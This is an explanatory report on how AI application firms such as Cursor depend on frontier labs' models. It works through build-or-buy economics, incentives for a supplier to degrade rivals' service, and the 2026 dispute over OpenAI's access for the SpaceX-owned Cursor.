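# How AI application firms' dependence on frontier labs' models affects competition and safety spending

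## How application firms buy frontier models, and what dependence means

An AI application firm is a company whose product runs on a model that it did not train, or did not train from scratch. Many of these firms rent the model from a frontier lab, one of the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. The labs also sell applications. OpenAI has ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, Anthropic has Claude Code, and Google has built its Gemini models into search and Gmail. An application firm can therefore buy its most important input from a lab that competes with it for customers. Such a lab is an integrated supplier.

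Coding tools are the clearest case. Anysphere's Cursor, which helps programmers write and repair software, ran largely on Anthropic's Claude models for much of its life. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a direct competitor to Cursor, which was one of Anthropic's best customers according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). The same article cites an estimate from the research firm CB Insights that Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the AI coding tool market, totaling more than 70%.

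### From the lab to the user

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer relies on those below it. Actual supply chains branch more than that. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, and the app's developer adapts it using records from two unrelated hospitals.

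The lab trains a model by running a very large body of text and code through a learning procedure. This produces weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. The lab normally keeps the weights of its strongest models to itself and sells API access, which lets customers use a model over the network through an application programming interface, a fixed format for requests from one program to another.

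When a programmer asks an application like Cursor to fix a bug, the application selects the files likely to be relevant, adds its standing instructions (the prompt) and a list of tools the model may call, such as a file search or a test run, and sends everything to the lab's servers. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the application runs it on the programmer's machine and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the bug is fixed or the model stops. The application firm has built the prompt, the tools, the interface and the software that selects the data, but it never holds the model. Stucke and Ezrachi point out in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that a buyer of API access can't see the code, training data or weights, while its own data and its users' data go to the supplier with every request.

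Some firms also fine-tune the model, training it a little more on examples from their own field. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats this as joint production, in which the lab provides the base model and computing power, and the buyer provides specialised data and expertise. When the lab hosts the fine-tuned model, the buyer's investment lasts only as long as the lab keeps the base model in service. OpenAI's fine-tuned models stop working on the day it retires their base model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

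Labs usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than an English word, with a higher price for the tokens the model writes than for those the buyer sends. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin. A bug fix that needs 30 requests, each with 40,000 tokens of code and instructions going in and 1,000 tokens coming out, would use 1.2 million input tokens ($2.40) and 30,000 output tokens ($0.30), for a total of $2.70. But most of the input repeats from one request to the next, and OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens for repeated input that it has stored. If nine tenths of the input qualifies, the bill drops to about 65 cents. Careful engineering by the application firm can therefore affect its bill as much as the list price does.

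An application firm's costs rise with every request, but its customers often pay a flat monthly fee. Cursor had little freedom over its prices because Anthropic and OpenAI sell cheap flat-rate plans for their own tools, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

### Three kinds of buyer

Cursor has bought models in three different capacities, and "rival" meant something different in each.

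A startup that begins by building only an application buys access to a model because developing its own can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). The startup and its supplier compete only for users. When a programmer leaves Claude Code for Cursor, Anthropic loses a subscription but still sells the tokens as long as Cursor sends the work to Claude.

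In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights are published for others to run and modify. Cursor remained an application firm, since it had not trained the model from scratch, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not bill for the requests that Composer handles. Cursor now competes with them to supply the model, though only for coding and somewhat below the frontier. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that on several independent coding tests, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 beat the next version, Composer 2.5, which cost less to run. Writers on regulation sometimes reserve the term "downstream developer" for firms that adapt models as Cursor did. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) applies it to anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model, which excludes a company that only sends prompts to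 one.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's lab xAI in February 2026, had agreed to pay $60 billion in stock for Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor. A lab that buys access to another lab's model also competes with that lab in building frontier models. The buyer can erode the seller's lead by testing its own models against the rented one, using it to speed up its engineers, or training on its outputs (distillation). Anthropic had already cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying that OpenAI had used Claude in tests ahead of the launch of GPT-5. In January 2026 it also blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

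The labs' contracts differ in what they forbid. Google and OpenAI, in the terms that Brookings quotes, forbid customers to use their services or outputs to develop competing models, which affects Composer and xAI but not an application that only offers coding tools. Anthropic forbids use of its services to build "a competing product or service". Read literally, that would cover Cursor from the day Claude Code went on sale. Anthropic could choose to apply the clause that way but has not. In August 2026, after SpaceX had acquired Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that the company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor, as Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported.

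### Defining and measuring dependence

An application firm's dependence on a supplier is how much expected profit it would lose if the supplier withdrew, degraded or repriced its model, even after the firm had switched as well as it could. Dependence is D = V₀ − V₁, where V₀ is the profit the firm expects on present terms and V₁ is the most it could expect after the change, minus switching costs.

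A firm's dependence on a model is mostly a matter of how easily it can switch, as OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5 mini in December 2026 illustrates. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement. By TecAdmin's figures, Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, up from $0.25 and $2 for GPT-5 mini. A firm that needs Terra's quality faces roughly that increase, which is a serious loss. A firm that uses the model to sort emails may find GPT-6 Luna good enough and save a little, because Luna is cheaper than GPT-5 mini was.

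Hopkins and colleagues formalise the technical half of this idea. They treat the supply chain as a graph in which each component results from applying an operation to the components upstream of it. They call control "dispersed" when an upstream organisation can change its component so that no operation available to the downstream firm restores the product's original behaviour. New prompts and further fine-tuning then cannot repair the damage, and the firm may have to change supplier. The commercial half is how much the firm loses by switching, which can be roughly measured in four ways.

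The share of requests, or of model spending, that goes to one supplier is the easiest measure of dependence to observe. The two shares can differ a lot. If 5% of a firm's requests go to a model that costs five times as much per request as the rest, that model accounts for about a fifth of the firm's model spending.

The cost and time of switching are harder to see from outside the firm. Part of the work is adapting software to a different interface. In a survey of 18 companies that host open-weight models, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that an average of 12.2 of them offered a given model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, and 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's. Software can translate between the formats, with some risk. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a system that extracts data from technical datasheets, the system's developers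 sent requests in Anthropic's format to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In one configuration, the server rejected every document. In another, the system finished its work correctly, but the record of the model's reasoning was lost and no error appeared. The second kind of fault adds more to the cost of switching because a firm can find it only by testing.

Measuring how much quality a firm loses by switching models requires comparing results on its own tasks before and after the switch, and the loss depends on the pair of models. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested switches made mid-conversation. Some pairs did worse than a single model would have, but GPT-5 nano's success rate rose by about 13 percentage points when it took over from Claude Sonnet.

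How much a contract's notice period protects a buyer depends on how long the buyer needs to switch. A firm that needs 100 days and gets 76 days' notice faces 24 days of degraded service or no service. Cursor got 76 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August 2026 that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract provided for. For ordinary retirements of generally available models, OpenAI usually gives six months' notice. Google sometimes reroutes requests for an old model to a newer one. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that the buyer's code then keeps working while answers, speed and cost change.

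### Why share and dependence come apart

Two hypothetical firms each make an annual profit of $10 million. One summarises customer-service calls and sends 90% of its requests to a single lab, but several other models summarise calls equally well. The other sells a coding tool and sends that lab only 5% of its requests, but these are the hardest code repairs, which no other model can complete. Customers who bring in 30% of its profit subscribe for those repairs. The lab then withdraws its models, and both firms switch to the best alternatives they can find.

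| | Call summaries | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests with the lab | 90% | 5% |
| Engineering and testing to switch | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| First-year profit lost with departing customers | $0.1m | $3.0m |
| Dependence over the first year | $0.3m (3% of profit) | $3.2m (32% of profit) |

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the left-hand column. A question-answering service at the software company Verint, which handles 5.3 million chats a month, ran on one model, Claude 3 Haiku, that was approaching retirement. The team tried eleven replacements and moved most of the work to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It gave an estimated 9.8 percentage points more correct answers on the company's own test questions (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2) at a lower price. Rewriting the prompt made little difference. The result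 calls for caution because the test sets were small and Claude 3 Haiku was an old, inexpensive model that a newer one could easily beat. The task was also forgiving, since the model only had to answer from sources it was given.

The right-hand column is harder to document. When OpenAI gave notice, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, which International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* presented as a sign that the effect would be limited. It might have been, since users could still have brought their own OpenAI accounts. But on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned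 Grok Build access to its models* (2026). SpaceX accepted these conditions, which suggests that OpenAI's models were worth more to it than their 5% share of traffic would indicate. The financial terms are secret, though, and OpenAI may have wanted the deal at least as much.

### Three separate questions

OpenAI's August notice involved three issues that discussions of dependence often treat as one. It gave Cursor a reason to put more effort into its own coding model. OpenAI justified it partly on safety grounds, citing its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, its strongest forthcoming model. The notice also withheld future models from a competing lab's subsidiary. A policy that helps with one of these issues may make another worse.

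The dispute over capability is about whether firms that rent their models try less hard to make better products. One side expects them to hold back, because a supplier that also sells applications can copy what works, or weaken a competitor by refusing or worsening its access to the model, which is called foreclosure. The other side expects more competition, because renting lets in firms that could never have trained a model, and some of those firms later build their own.

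Safety spending means the money, staff, computing power and delay that a company accepts to reduce harm from a model or product. A firm can spend heavily on capability and little on safety, or the reverse. Pessimists think that supplier and buyer will each free-ride on the other's safety work. Optimists think that application firms competing for cautious customers will spend more on safety and press their suppliers to do the same.

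Competition among labs to build frontier models can speed up or slow down regardless of what happens to competition among applications. Some argue that application firms speed up the labs' race by paying for their next models and giving competing labs a way into the market. Others argue that renting models slows it down, because companies that can rent a good model have less reason to build frontier models themselves.

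## The case that dependence weakens competition on capability

Renting a model could make an application firm a weaker competitor in two ways. If the rented model is good enough, the firm may never develop its own, which leaves the labs with one fewer potential rival in models. A lab that also sells applications may

serve rival applications worse than its own, which weakens competition between applications by giving the rivals less reason to improve theirs. The second effect would partly offset the first, because poor service gives a firm a reason to build its own model.

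### Renting in place of building

Long before language models existed, economists studying patents worked out how access to another firm's technology can discourage a firm from developing its own. *Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984) studied a firm that owns a technology and expects a rival to enter its market. *Horizontal Licensing* (Hasson, 2004), an economics thesis that reviews this literature, reports Gallini's finding that the incumbent licenses its technology to the newcomer to dissuade it from doing further research of its own. The incumbent shares the market but reduces the risk that the newcomer will find something better.

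The newcomer gives up its research voluntarily. According to *Licensing and the Incentive for Innovation* (Mukherjee and Mukherjee, 2002), Gallini treated research as a search. In models of that type, a firm pays for each attempt to find a better technology and continues as long as the likely improvement on what it already has is worth the cost. A licence gives the firm a better technology to start with, so the likely improvement is smaller and the firm stops sooner.

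The same reasoning gives a simple test for a firm deciding whether to train its own model. Let F be the cost of trying, p the probability of success, π_own the profit with a successful model of its own, and π_now the profit the firm would earn without one. The firm builds if

p(π_own − π_now) > F

Suppose an attempt to build a model costs 4 (in hundreds of millions of dollars, say), has an even chance of success, and would bring a profit of 10 if it succeeded. A firm without access to a good model earns 1. Building is then worth 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5, which is more than it costs, so the firm goes ahead. If the firm can instead rent a model and earn 4, building adds only 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3, which is less than it costs. The firm drops the project because it can now earn more without building, even though the project's cost, chance of success and profit are unchanged.

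With these numbers, the firm builds its own model only if its profit without one is below 2. A lab that wanted to prevent the attempt would therefore need to leave the firm a profit of just over 2, and could collect the rest through its prices. This could be a good bargain for the lab, because if a successful rival model would reduce its profit by 8, an even chance of success is an expected loss of 4.

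Access changes the decision only when an attempt costs between 3 and 4.5, though. Below that range the firm builds even if it can rent, and above it the firm doesn't build even if it can't rent. This limits the argument considerably in AI, because a frontier model costs far more than most application firms could ever raise. A startup with $20 million that rents Claude would not otherwise have built a competitor to it. The argument could apply to large technology companies and to application firms rich enough to consider building a specialised model.

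Apple is perhaps the best candidate. Brookings notes that Apple chose to partner with Google for its AI model instead of spending hundreds of billions of dollars or more on another one. The test predicts this choice for a company with good access and a very expensive alternative. Apple's choice doesn't show that Google sold access to keep Apple out, or that Apple would otherwise have built a competitive model.

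Labs would probably sell access even if they ignored deterrence. In *Licensing the Market for Technology*, Arora and Fosfuri (1999) asked why companies license technology to firms that will compete with them. A licence earns the owner a fee but also adds a competitor, which lowers everyone's profits. A sole owner bears that whole loss, but when there are two owners, part of it falls on the other one.

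In a textbook market, an owner with a competitor can gain from licensing its technology even when a sole owner would lose. Suppose a single firm would earn 36, two firms 16 each, three firms 9 each and four firms 5.76 each, and that an owner can collect its licensee's entire profit as a fee. A sole owner that licenses to one new firm earns 2 × 16 = 32, less than the 36 it would earn alone. If one of two owners licenses, it earns 2 × 9 = 18 instead of 16, and the other owner's profit falls to 9. The other owner can then raise its profit to 2 × 5.76 = 11.52 by licensing too. Both owners therefore license, and each earns 11.52 instead of the 16 it would have earned if neither had. Arora and Fosfuri also find more licensing when the technologies lead to similar products, which is roughly the position of labs whose models have similar abilities.

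OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their models, but this is little evidence of whether they intend to discourage buyers from building their own. Access reduces a buyer's incentive to build whatever the labs intend. If anything, competition between the labs strengthens this effect. A single lab could hold a buyer's profit just above what the buyer would earn by building its own model, but a buyer with three labs to choose from will probably get better terms and so have even less reason to build.

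It is less clear that the buyer's decision slows innovation as a whole. *License to Be More Innovative* (Lin, 1997) concludes that it does, because licensing reduces the licensee's incentive to do research. In the same model, the patent holder's incentive rises once it has given up its lead, but not by enough to offset the licensee's reduced incentive. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) counts the elimination of inefficient research spending among the gains from licensing. If Apple's project would only have reproduced what Google already had, society loses little when Apple drops it, at least in the short run.

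Mukherjee and Mukherjee show that licensing can discourage or encourage research, depending on what the research costs. In their model, two competing firms start with equal production costs, and each can pay for research that lowers them. If only one firm does the research, it can license the result to the other for a fixed fee. Suppose the price of the product is 10 minus total output, research cuts the cost of a unit from 4 to 3, and the firms split the gain from a licence equally. Without licensing, the second firm does its own research if that costs less than about 2.7. With licensing, this limit falls to about 2.2, because the firm can buy a licence instead. But the prospect of a fee also raises the most that a lone innovator would pay for the research, from about 3.1 to 3.6. Licensing therefore deters the second firm from doing its own research when that costs between about 2.2 and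 2.7, but it also leads one firm to do research costing between about 3.1 and 3.6, which neither would otherwise have done.

Fees from application firms may help pay for models that no lab would have built for its own products alone. Even so, fewer firms could end up trying to build models. That would matter more to someone who worries mainly about the number of independent developers than to someone who wants the best possible model soon.

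### How a supplier could worsen rivals' service

Selling access also gives a lab some control over its competitors' products. Hasson describes a result by Shapiro (1985), in which a firm licenses a competitor in order to control the competitor's production costs through the royalty. A price per token works in much the same way. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) examines service quality, which is harder for a buyer to monitor than price.

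The model has one integrated supplier and a number of rival applications that buy access from it. Customers choose one of the applications or none. They judge each by its price and its quality,

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the quality of the model service the application receives, including its speed, reliability, available features and how much text the model accepts, and e is the application firm's own effort on the product. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the product's quality that comes from the model. Besanson suggests 0.7 to 0.8 for coding tools, as a matter of judgement.

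The supplier first sets the price of access, the service for its own application and the service for rivals. Rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter choose their effort and prices, and then customers choose.

When the supplier worsens the rivals' service, it saves some computing cost and some customers move to its own application, where it earns a margin. But some rivals stop paying for access. Besanson's first proposition weighs these effects against each other. With slightly changed symbols, the gap between the service to the supplier's own application (q_U) and the service to each rival (q_R) is

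q_U − q_R = (1/γ) × { α m s_U [(1 − s_U) + s_R] − fρη/q_R }

The supplier's margin on its own application is m. The market shares of its application and of each rival are s_U and s_R, and γ measures how steeply the cost of better service rises. The first half of the bracket is the value of the customers the supplier could win. The second half is the access revenue at risk, where f is the fee that each rival pays, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, and η is the percentage by which this probability rises when service improves by 1%. Besanson uses η to cover rivals closing down, moving to another supplier, or moving only part of their work, so η is high when switching is easy.

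The gap can't be read straight off the formula, because q_R also appears on the right-hand side. The underlying conditions are easier to use:

q_U = α m s_U (1 − s_U)/γ

γq_R² + α m s_U s_R q_R = fρη

Suppose a supplier's application has half the market, four rivals have 10% each, and the remaining 10% of customers use none of them. The parameters are α = 0.8, m = 2, γ = 1, f = 0.35 and ρ = 0.8. Market shares are fixed here, although they would change in a full solution. The supplier's own application gets service of 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. The service rivals get depends on how easily they can leave.

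| | Switching is hard (η = 0.2) | Switching is easy (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Service to the supplier's own application | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Most profitable service to each rival | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Gap | 0.20 | −0.09 |

When switching is hard, the supplier does best by giving rivals half the service that its own application gets. When switching is easy, doing this would lose the supplier too much access revenue, and the formula gives rivals slightly better service than the supplier's own application. Besanson considers that outcome implausible, and the full model can discourage it with an extra cost. In this example, the boundary between the two cases is at η of about 0.69.

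However, the rivals lose less than the full gap, because even a supplier with no application of its own would limit its service. In the hard-switching case, setting m to zero raises the rivals' service to 0.24, so the supplier's presence in the application market lowers it by about 0.04. Most of the 0.20 gap exists because the supplier serves its own product well. With easy switching, the supplier's presence also lowers the rivals' service by about 0.04, from 0.53 to 0.49. Easy switching gets the rivals much better service, but in this model the supplier still has a reason to hold a little back.

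Worse service also lowers the rival's effort, and here the model speaks most directly to competition on capability. A firm keeps improving its application until a further improvement costs more than the extra sales bring in. In Besanson's model this gives

e = ((1 − α)/k) × (price − cost) × s(1 − s)

where k is the cost of effort and s is the firm's market share. Customers in the model choose according to a standard formula (logit demand) that makes the firm's margin equal to 1/(1 − s). Substituting this leaves e = (1 − α)s/k, so effort is proportional to market share. If slower responses cut a rival's share from 10% to 8%, it reduces its own effort by a fifth, because each improvement now pays off with fewer customers. Its users then have a slower model inside a product that its maker has done less to improve.

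This link between share and effort comes from the model's assumptions. A firm that loses customers may well work harder to win them back, especially if it expects to close otherwise. Besanson's firms can only adjust their effort. They can't change their kind of business or train their own AI model.

### Lock-in over time

A supplier may treat rivals well at first and worse later. In the first period of Besanson's two-period version, the supplier attracts rivals by offering them equal service, and they spend money building their products around its model. In the second period, the supplier lowers the service until each rival is indifferent between staying and switching. A rival that could earn 4 with another supplier but would have to spend 1 to switch will stay as long as it earns at least 3.

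A rival earning 5 on the original terms therefore has a dependence of 2, so its supplier can take almost 2 before the rival leaves. If rivals foresee this, some may never enter. Besanson finds that efficient entry fails when the supplier's later gains exceed what the rival expected to earn at the start.

The build-or-buy test also limits the supplier, because in the earlier example the firm would find it worth building again if its profit were pushed below 2. But that limit may weaken while the firm rents. If letting its researchers go has raised the cost of an attempt from 4 to 5, the firm wouldn't gain from building even if its profit fell to zero, since an even chance of earning 10 is worth only 5. A firm could therefore make a sensible choice to rent each year and end up with no credible threat to build. This is the most worrying version of the case, but it depends on both arguments and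 assumes that the firm learns little about building models from renting them.

### How far to trust the model

Besanson's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Besanson acknowledges several of its limits. Its economic model has only one supplier, so other labs appear only through η. It also treats all rivals as identical.

In the model, rivals also pay a flat fee for access, an assumption that probably overstates the supplier's incentive to degrade their service. Under a flat fee, the supplier loses no access revenue when a customer leaves a rival that stays in business. Labs usually charge per token, so they do lose revenue when that happens. Suppose a lab earns $8 a month from the tokens used by a rival's customer and would earn $10 from the same person as its own subscriber. Winning that customer adds $2 to its profit under per-token pricing, compared with $10 under a flat fee.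 If the lab sells its own subscriptions cheaply, it could even lose money by taking customers from firms that pay it per token.

The paper's figures for actual companies are much weaker than its reasoning and shouldn't count as evidence about those companies. Besanson reports an implied service gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, and calls these illustrative, but they don't follow from the stated inputs. For Google, the paper uses α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and γ = 1. Since s_U(1 − s_U) can't exceed a quarter, the service to Google's own applications can be at most 0.08, and so can the gap. Solving for the rivals' service with the paper's other baseline values gives about 0.19, which means no discrimination against them.

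Besanson makes a more useful qualitative point, that a lab earning most of its revenue from selling access has more to lose by annoying the firms that buy it. By the estimates the paper uses, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and API access, while about 66% of OpenAI's came from ChatGPT. This incentive may give customers little protection in a single market such as coding, where Anthropic's own tool is a large business and competes with several of them.

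Nobody had systematically measured the service gap as of April 2026, and Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than rival coding tools. Developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse shortly before Anthropic released its successor. Some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects, which the company denied doing deliberately. Complaints like these would arise whether a supplier was quietly degrading its service or was short of computing power.

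Besanson proposes an audit to tell these apart. Testers would send identical requests through a lab's own application and its API, at the same time of day over several months, and compare speed and errors. The comparison would be rough, because a lab's own application often includes instructions, stored results and tools that API customers don't get, some of which are ordinary product features.

Outright refusal is easier to observe. According to Brookings, Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf's access to its models in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf and Anthropic was building up Claude Code. The case shows that a lab will sometimes give up access revenue for strategic reasons. It doesn't show whether Windsurf's role as a competing application mattered more than the prospect of it joining a competing lab.

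### Evidence from earlier platforms

Amazon and Google have competed with the firms on their platforms for much longer than AI labs have. Research on them is only an analogy for AI, but it covers how real firms responded to that competition.

Besanson cites a study of Amazon by Zhu and Liu (2018), *Competing with Complementors*. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods itself. Zhu and Liu followed a large set of the independent sellers' products to see which ones Amazon later began to sell. Amazon was more likely to start selling products that were popular and well rated. Its entry appeared to discourage the affected small sellers from growing their business on the platform. Customers, however, gained from cheaper shipping, and demand for the products rose.

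Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, studied how Android app developers responded when Google became more likely to enter their markets. The developers put less work into the threatened apps, raised those apps' prices, and shifted effort to new apps and to others that Google did not threaten. This supports the claim that fear of a platform's owner can weaken competition in a particular product, even before the owner acts. It doesn't support the broader claim that firms stop innovating. Wen and Zhu suggest that the shift may have reduced wasteful duplication, since many apps already offered similar features.

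An AI application firm can resist its supplier more easily than an Amazon seller or an Android developer can. The seller needs Amazon's customers, and the developer needs the phones that run Google's software. A coding tool needs a good model, but it can often get one from another lab, and it usually finds its own customers. However, an application firm may have nowhere to move its effort if its supplier can enter many application markets at once.

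### The prediction that newcomers would stay in applications

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted that these pressures would lead a few established firms to control the leading models and confine newcomers to the "application layer", much as smartphone app developers build on systems that Apple and Google control.

Azoulay and colleagues begin by asking whether the inventor of a new technology can keep others from learning how it works, and whether using it requires other assets that are hard to obtain. They thought patents and secrecy would give AI leaders little lasting protection. They put more weight on the other assets, such as computing power, private training data, the ability to serve a model to many users, and the information a lab gathers from those users. They see Google's search engine and Amazon's shop as precedents, because competitors understood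 the technology behind both and still could not displace them.

They also expected concentrated control of the models to reduce the incentive to innovate in applications. The main possible exception they saw was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken the others. Meta, which was publishing the weights of its Llama models, was the obvious candidate.

The prediction of concentration has held up well. Brookings cites an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together had almost 90% of the $37 billion enterprise market at the end of 2025. The leaders' positions have been much less stable. Besanson reports figures that put Anthropic's share of business use of models at about 12% in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead. Control of complementary assets may keep most firms out of the market, but it has not stopped the leaders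 from overtaking one another.

Brookings did not count Meta as a significant supplier by March 2026, and named Chinese open-weight models as the way around a possible blockade by American labs. Martin Casado of the investment firm a16z estimated an 80% chance that a startup seeking the firm's money uses a Chinese open model. In-house developers at large companies used such models much less. So the open alternative that Azoulay and colleagues described as an exception does exist, although several companies provide it, mostly to smaller customers.

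Not all newcomers have stayed in applications either, since Cursor later adapted its own coding model. The bigger departure from the smartphone pattern is the scale on which the labs have moved into applications. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised services to those professions, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, because most law firms and banks will still want an outside vendor to check software they rely on.

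Brookings links the labs' move into applications to the growing similarity of their models. If customers see the models as interchangeable, access becomes a low-margin business, and labs need income from applications to justify their spending on data centres. This lowers the access fee f in Besanson's formula and gives the lab more reason to raise its application margin m. A lower f and a higher m both make it more profitable for the lab to give rivals worse service. But similar models are also easier to swap, which raises η and makes degradation less profitable.

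Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers can still switch to other models. Brookings points out that an application firm that loses access to Claude can move to an equally capable model from OpenAI or Google. One lab may therefore achieve little by cutting off competitors on its own. But all three labs now sell applications to the same businesses, and each reserves some right to cut off competitors. If all three used those rights against the same kinds of application, η would fall for everyone at once, and buyers would be left with open-weight models.

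## The case that bought access creates new rivals

Renting a model can also be a step towards building one. An application firm that starts with a rented model can win customers before it spends anything on training. It can later finance its own model with those customers' payments, or with money from investors they attract. It can also learn from customers' requests what that model needs to do well. On this view, labs that sell access help create some of their future competitors.

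### Customers first, a model later

In the build-or-buy example, a firm that could earn 4 by renting didn't build a model, because an attempt cost 4 and its even chance of earning 10 instead added only 3 on average. That example kept the chance of success fixed. But a coding firm that has served programmers for two years has real bugs to test a model on and records of which suggestions its users kept. If this experience raises its chance of success to 0.7, building adds 0.7 × (10 − 4) = 4.2 on average, slightly more than the attempt costs, so the firm builds. If the chance were below two thirds, it would still rent.

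A supplier that expected the firm to try building its own model could lower its prices. If the attempt has a 0.7 chance of success, the firm builds only if renting earns it less than about 4.3 (10 − 4/0.7), so the supplier could prevent the attempt by cutting its price enough to give the firm another 0.3. If a successful rival would cost the supplier 8, as in the earlier example, the price cut would avoid an expected loss of 5.6 (0.7 × 8). Such a cut is less likely when there are several suppliers, because the lab that made it would bear the whole cost while the other labs shared the benefit.

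Most startups can't afford to try building their own model, but selling a product that runs on a rented one can put them in a position to try. A startup may also avoid paying for a whole model by adapting one whose weights someone else has published. If this cuts the cost in the example from 4 to 1, the firm builds even with a chance of 0.5. The resulting model will probably be good only in the firm's own field.

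It is uncertain how much a firm learns about building models by buying access to one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes experience that a firm can reuse with another model from experience that helps only with its current model. A coding firm gains both. Its collection of real bugs is useful for testing any model, including one it builds itself, but a prompt its engineers have tuned for Claude mainly gives it a reason to stay with Claude.

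### How Cursor went from customer to competitor

Cursor is the clearest example of a firm that did this. It grew by using models from OpenAI, which had supplied it for nearly four years by August 2026, and from Anthropic, which became a direct competitor when it launched Claude Code.

By March 2026 Cursor had its own coding model, Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every part of the build-or-buy test had moved in favour of building. Competition from Claude Code had made renting models less profitable, Kimi had saved Cursor the cost of training a model from scratch, and Cursor's experience with programmers had probably improved its chance of success.

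A partnership with SpaceX then brought Cursor closer to the frontier. In July 2026 SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor. Elon Musk called it an "Opus-class model", referring to Anthropic's Opus line, and the company published a chart in which it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These are the seller's own claims, but the price is easier to check. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest version at the time. Before discounts, the bug fix in the earlier example would have cost $2.58 with Grok and $6.90 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it costs $2.70 with the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Competition from Grok may have helped lower OpenAI's price, but newer models often get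 cheaper anyway.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken agreements before. It accused Twitter of breaking its contract after Musk bought the company, and xAI of violating its terms of service. Both are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra.

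The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, so OpenAI had a reason to give notice even if it hoped to negotiate.

OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. The research firm IDC (2026) judged that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by removing a leading alternative for programmers who wanted to use OpenAI's models. It also expected the withdrawal to give SpaceX more reason to combine Cursor with Grok and compete with the best coding models. If IDC was right, OpenAI's refusal to supply Cursor would have helped to create a stronger competitor to its own models.

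Cursor's Michael Truell said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, thought OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to, because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. Truell said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, but Cursor had already added Composer and Grok by then, so the figure doesn't show how much it needed OpenAI while it was growing.

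Anthropic made the opposite choice within hours and said it would keep supporting Claude in Cursor, according to The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Anthropic competed with SpaceX too, and its coding tool competed with Cursor. But it also rented computing power from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month, so a dispute could have been expensive. Because the two labs chose differently, it is hard to treat either choice as the normal response to a customer that becomes a rival.

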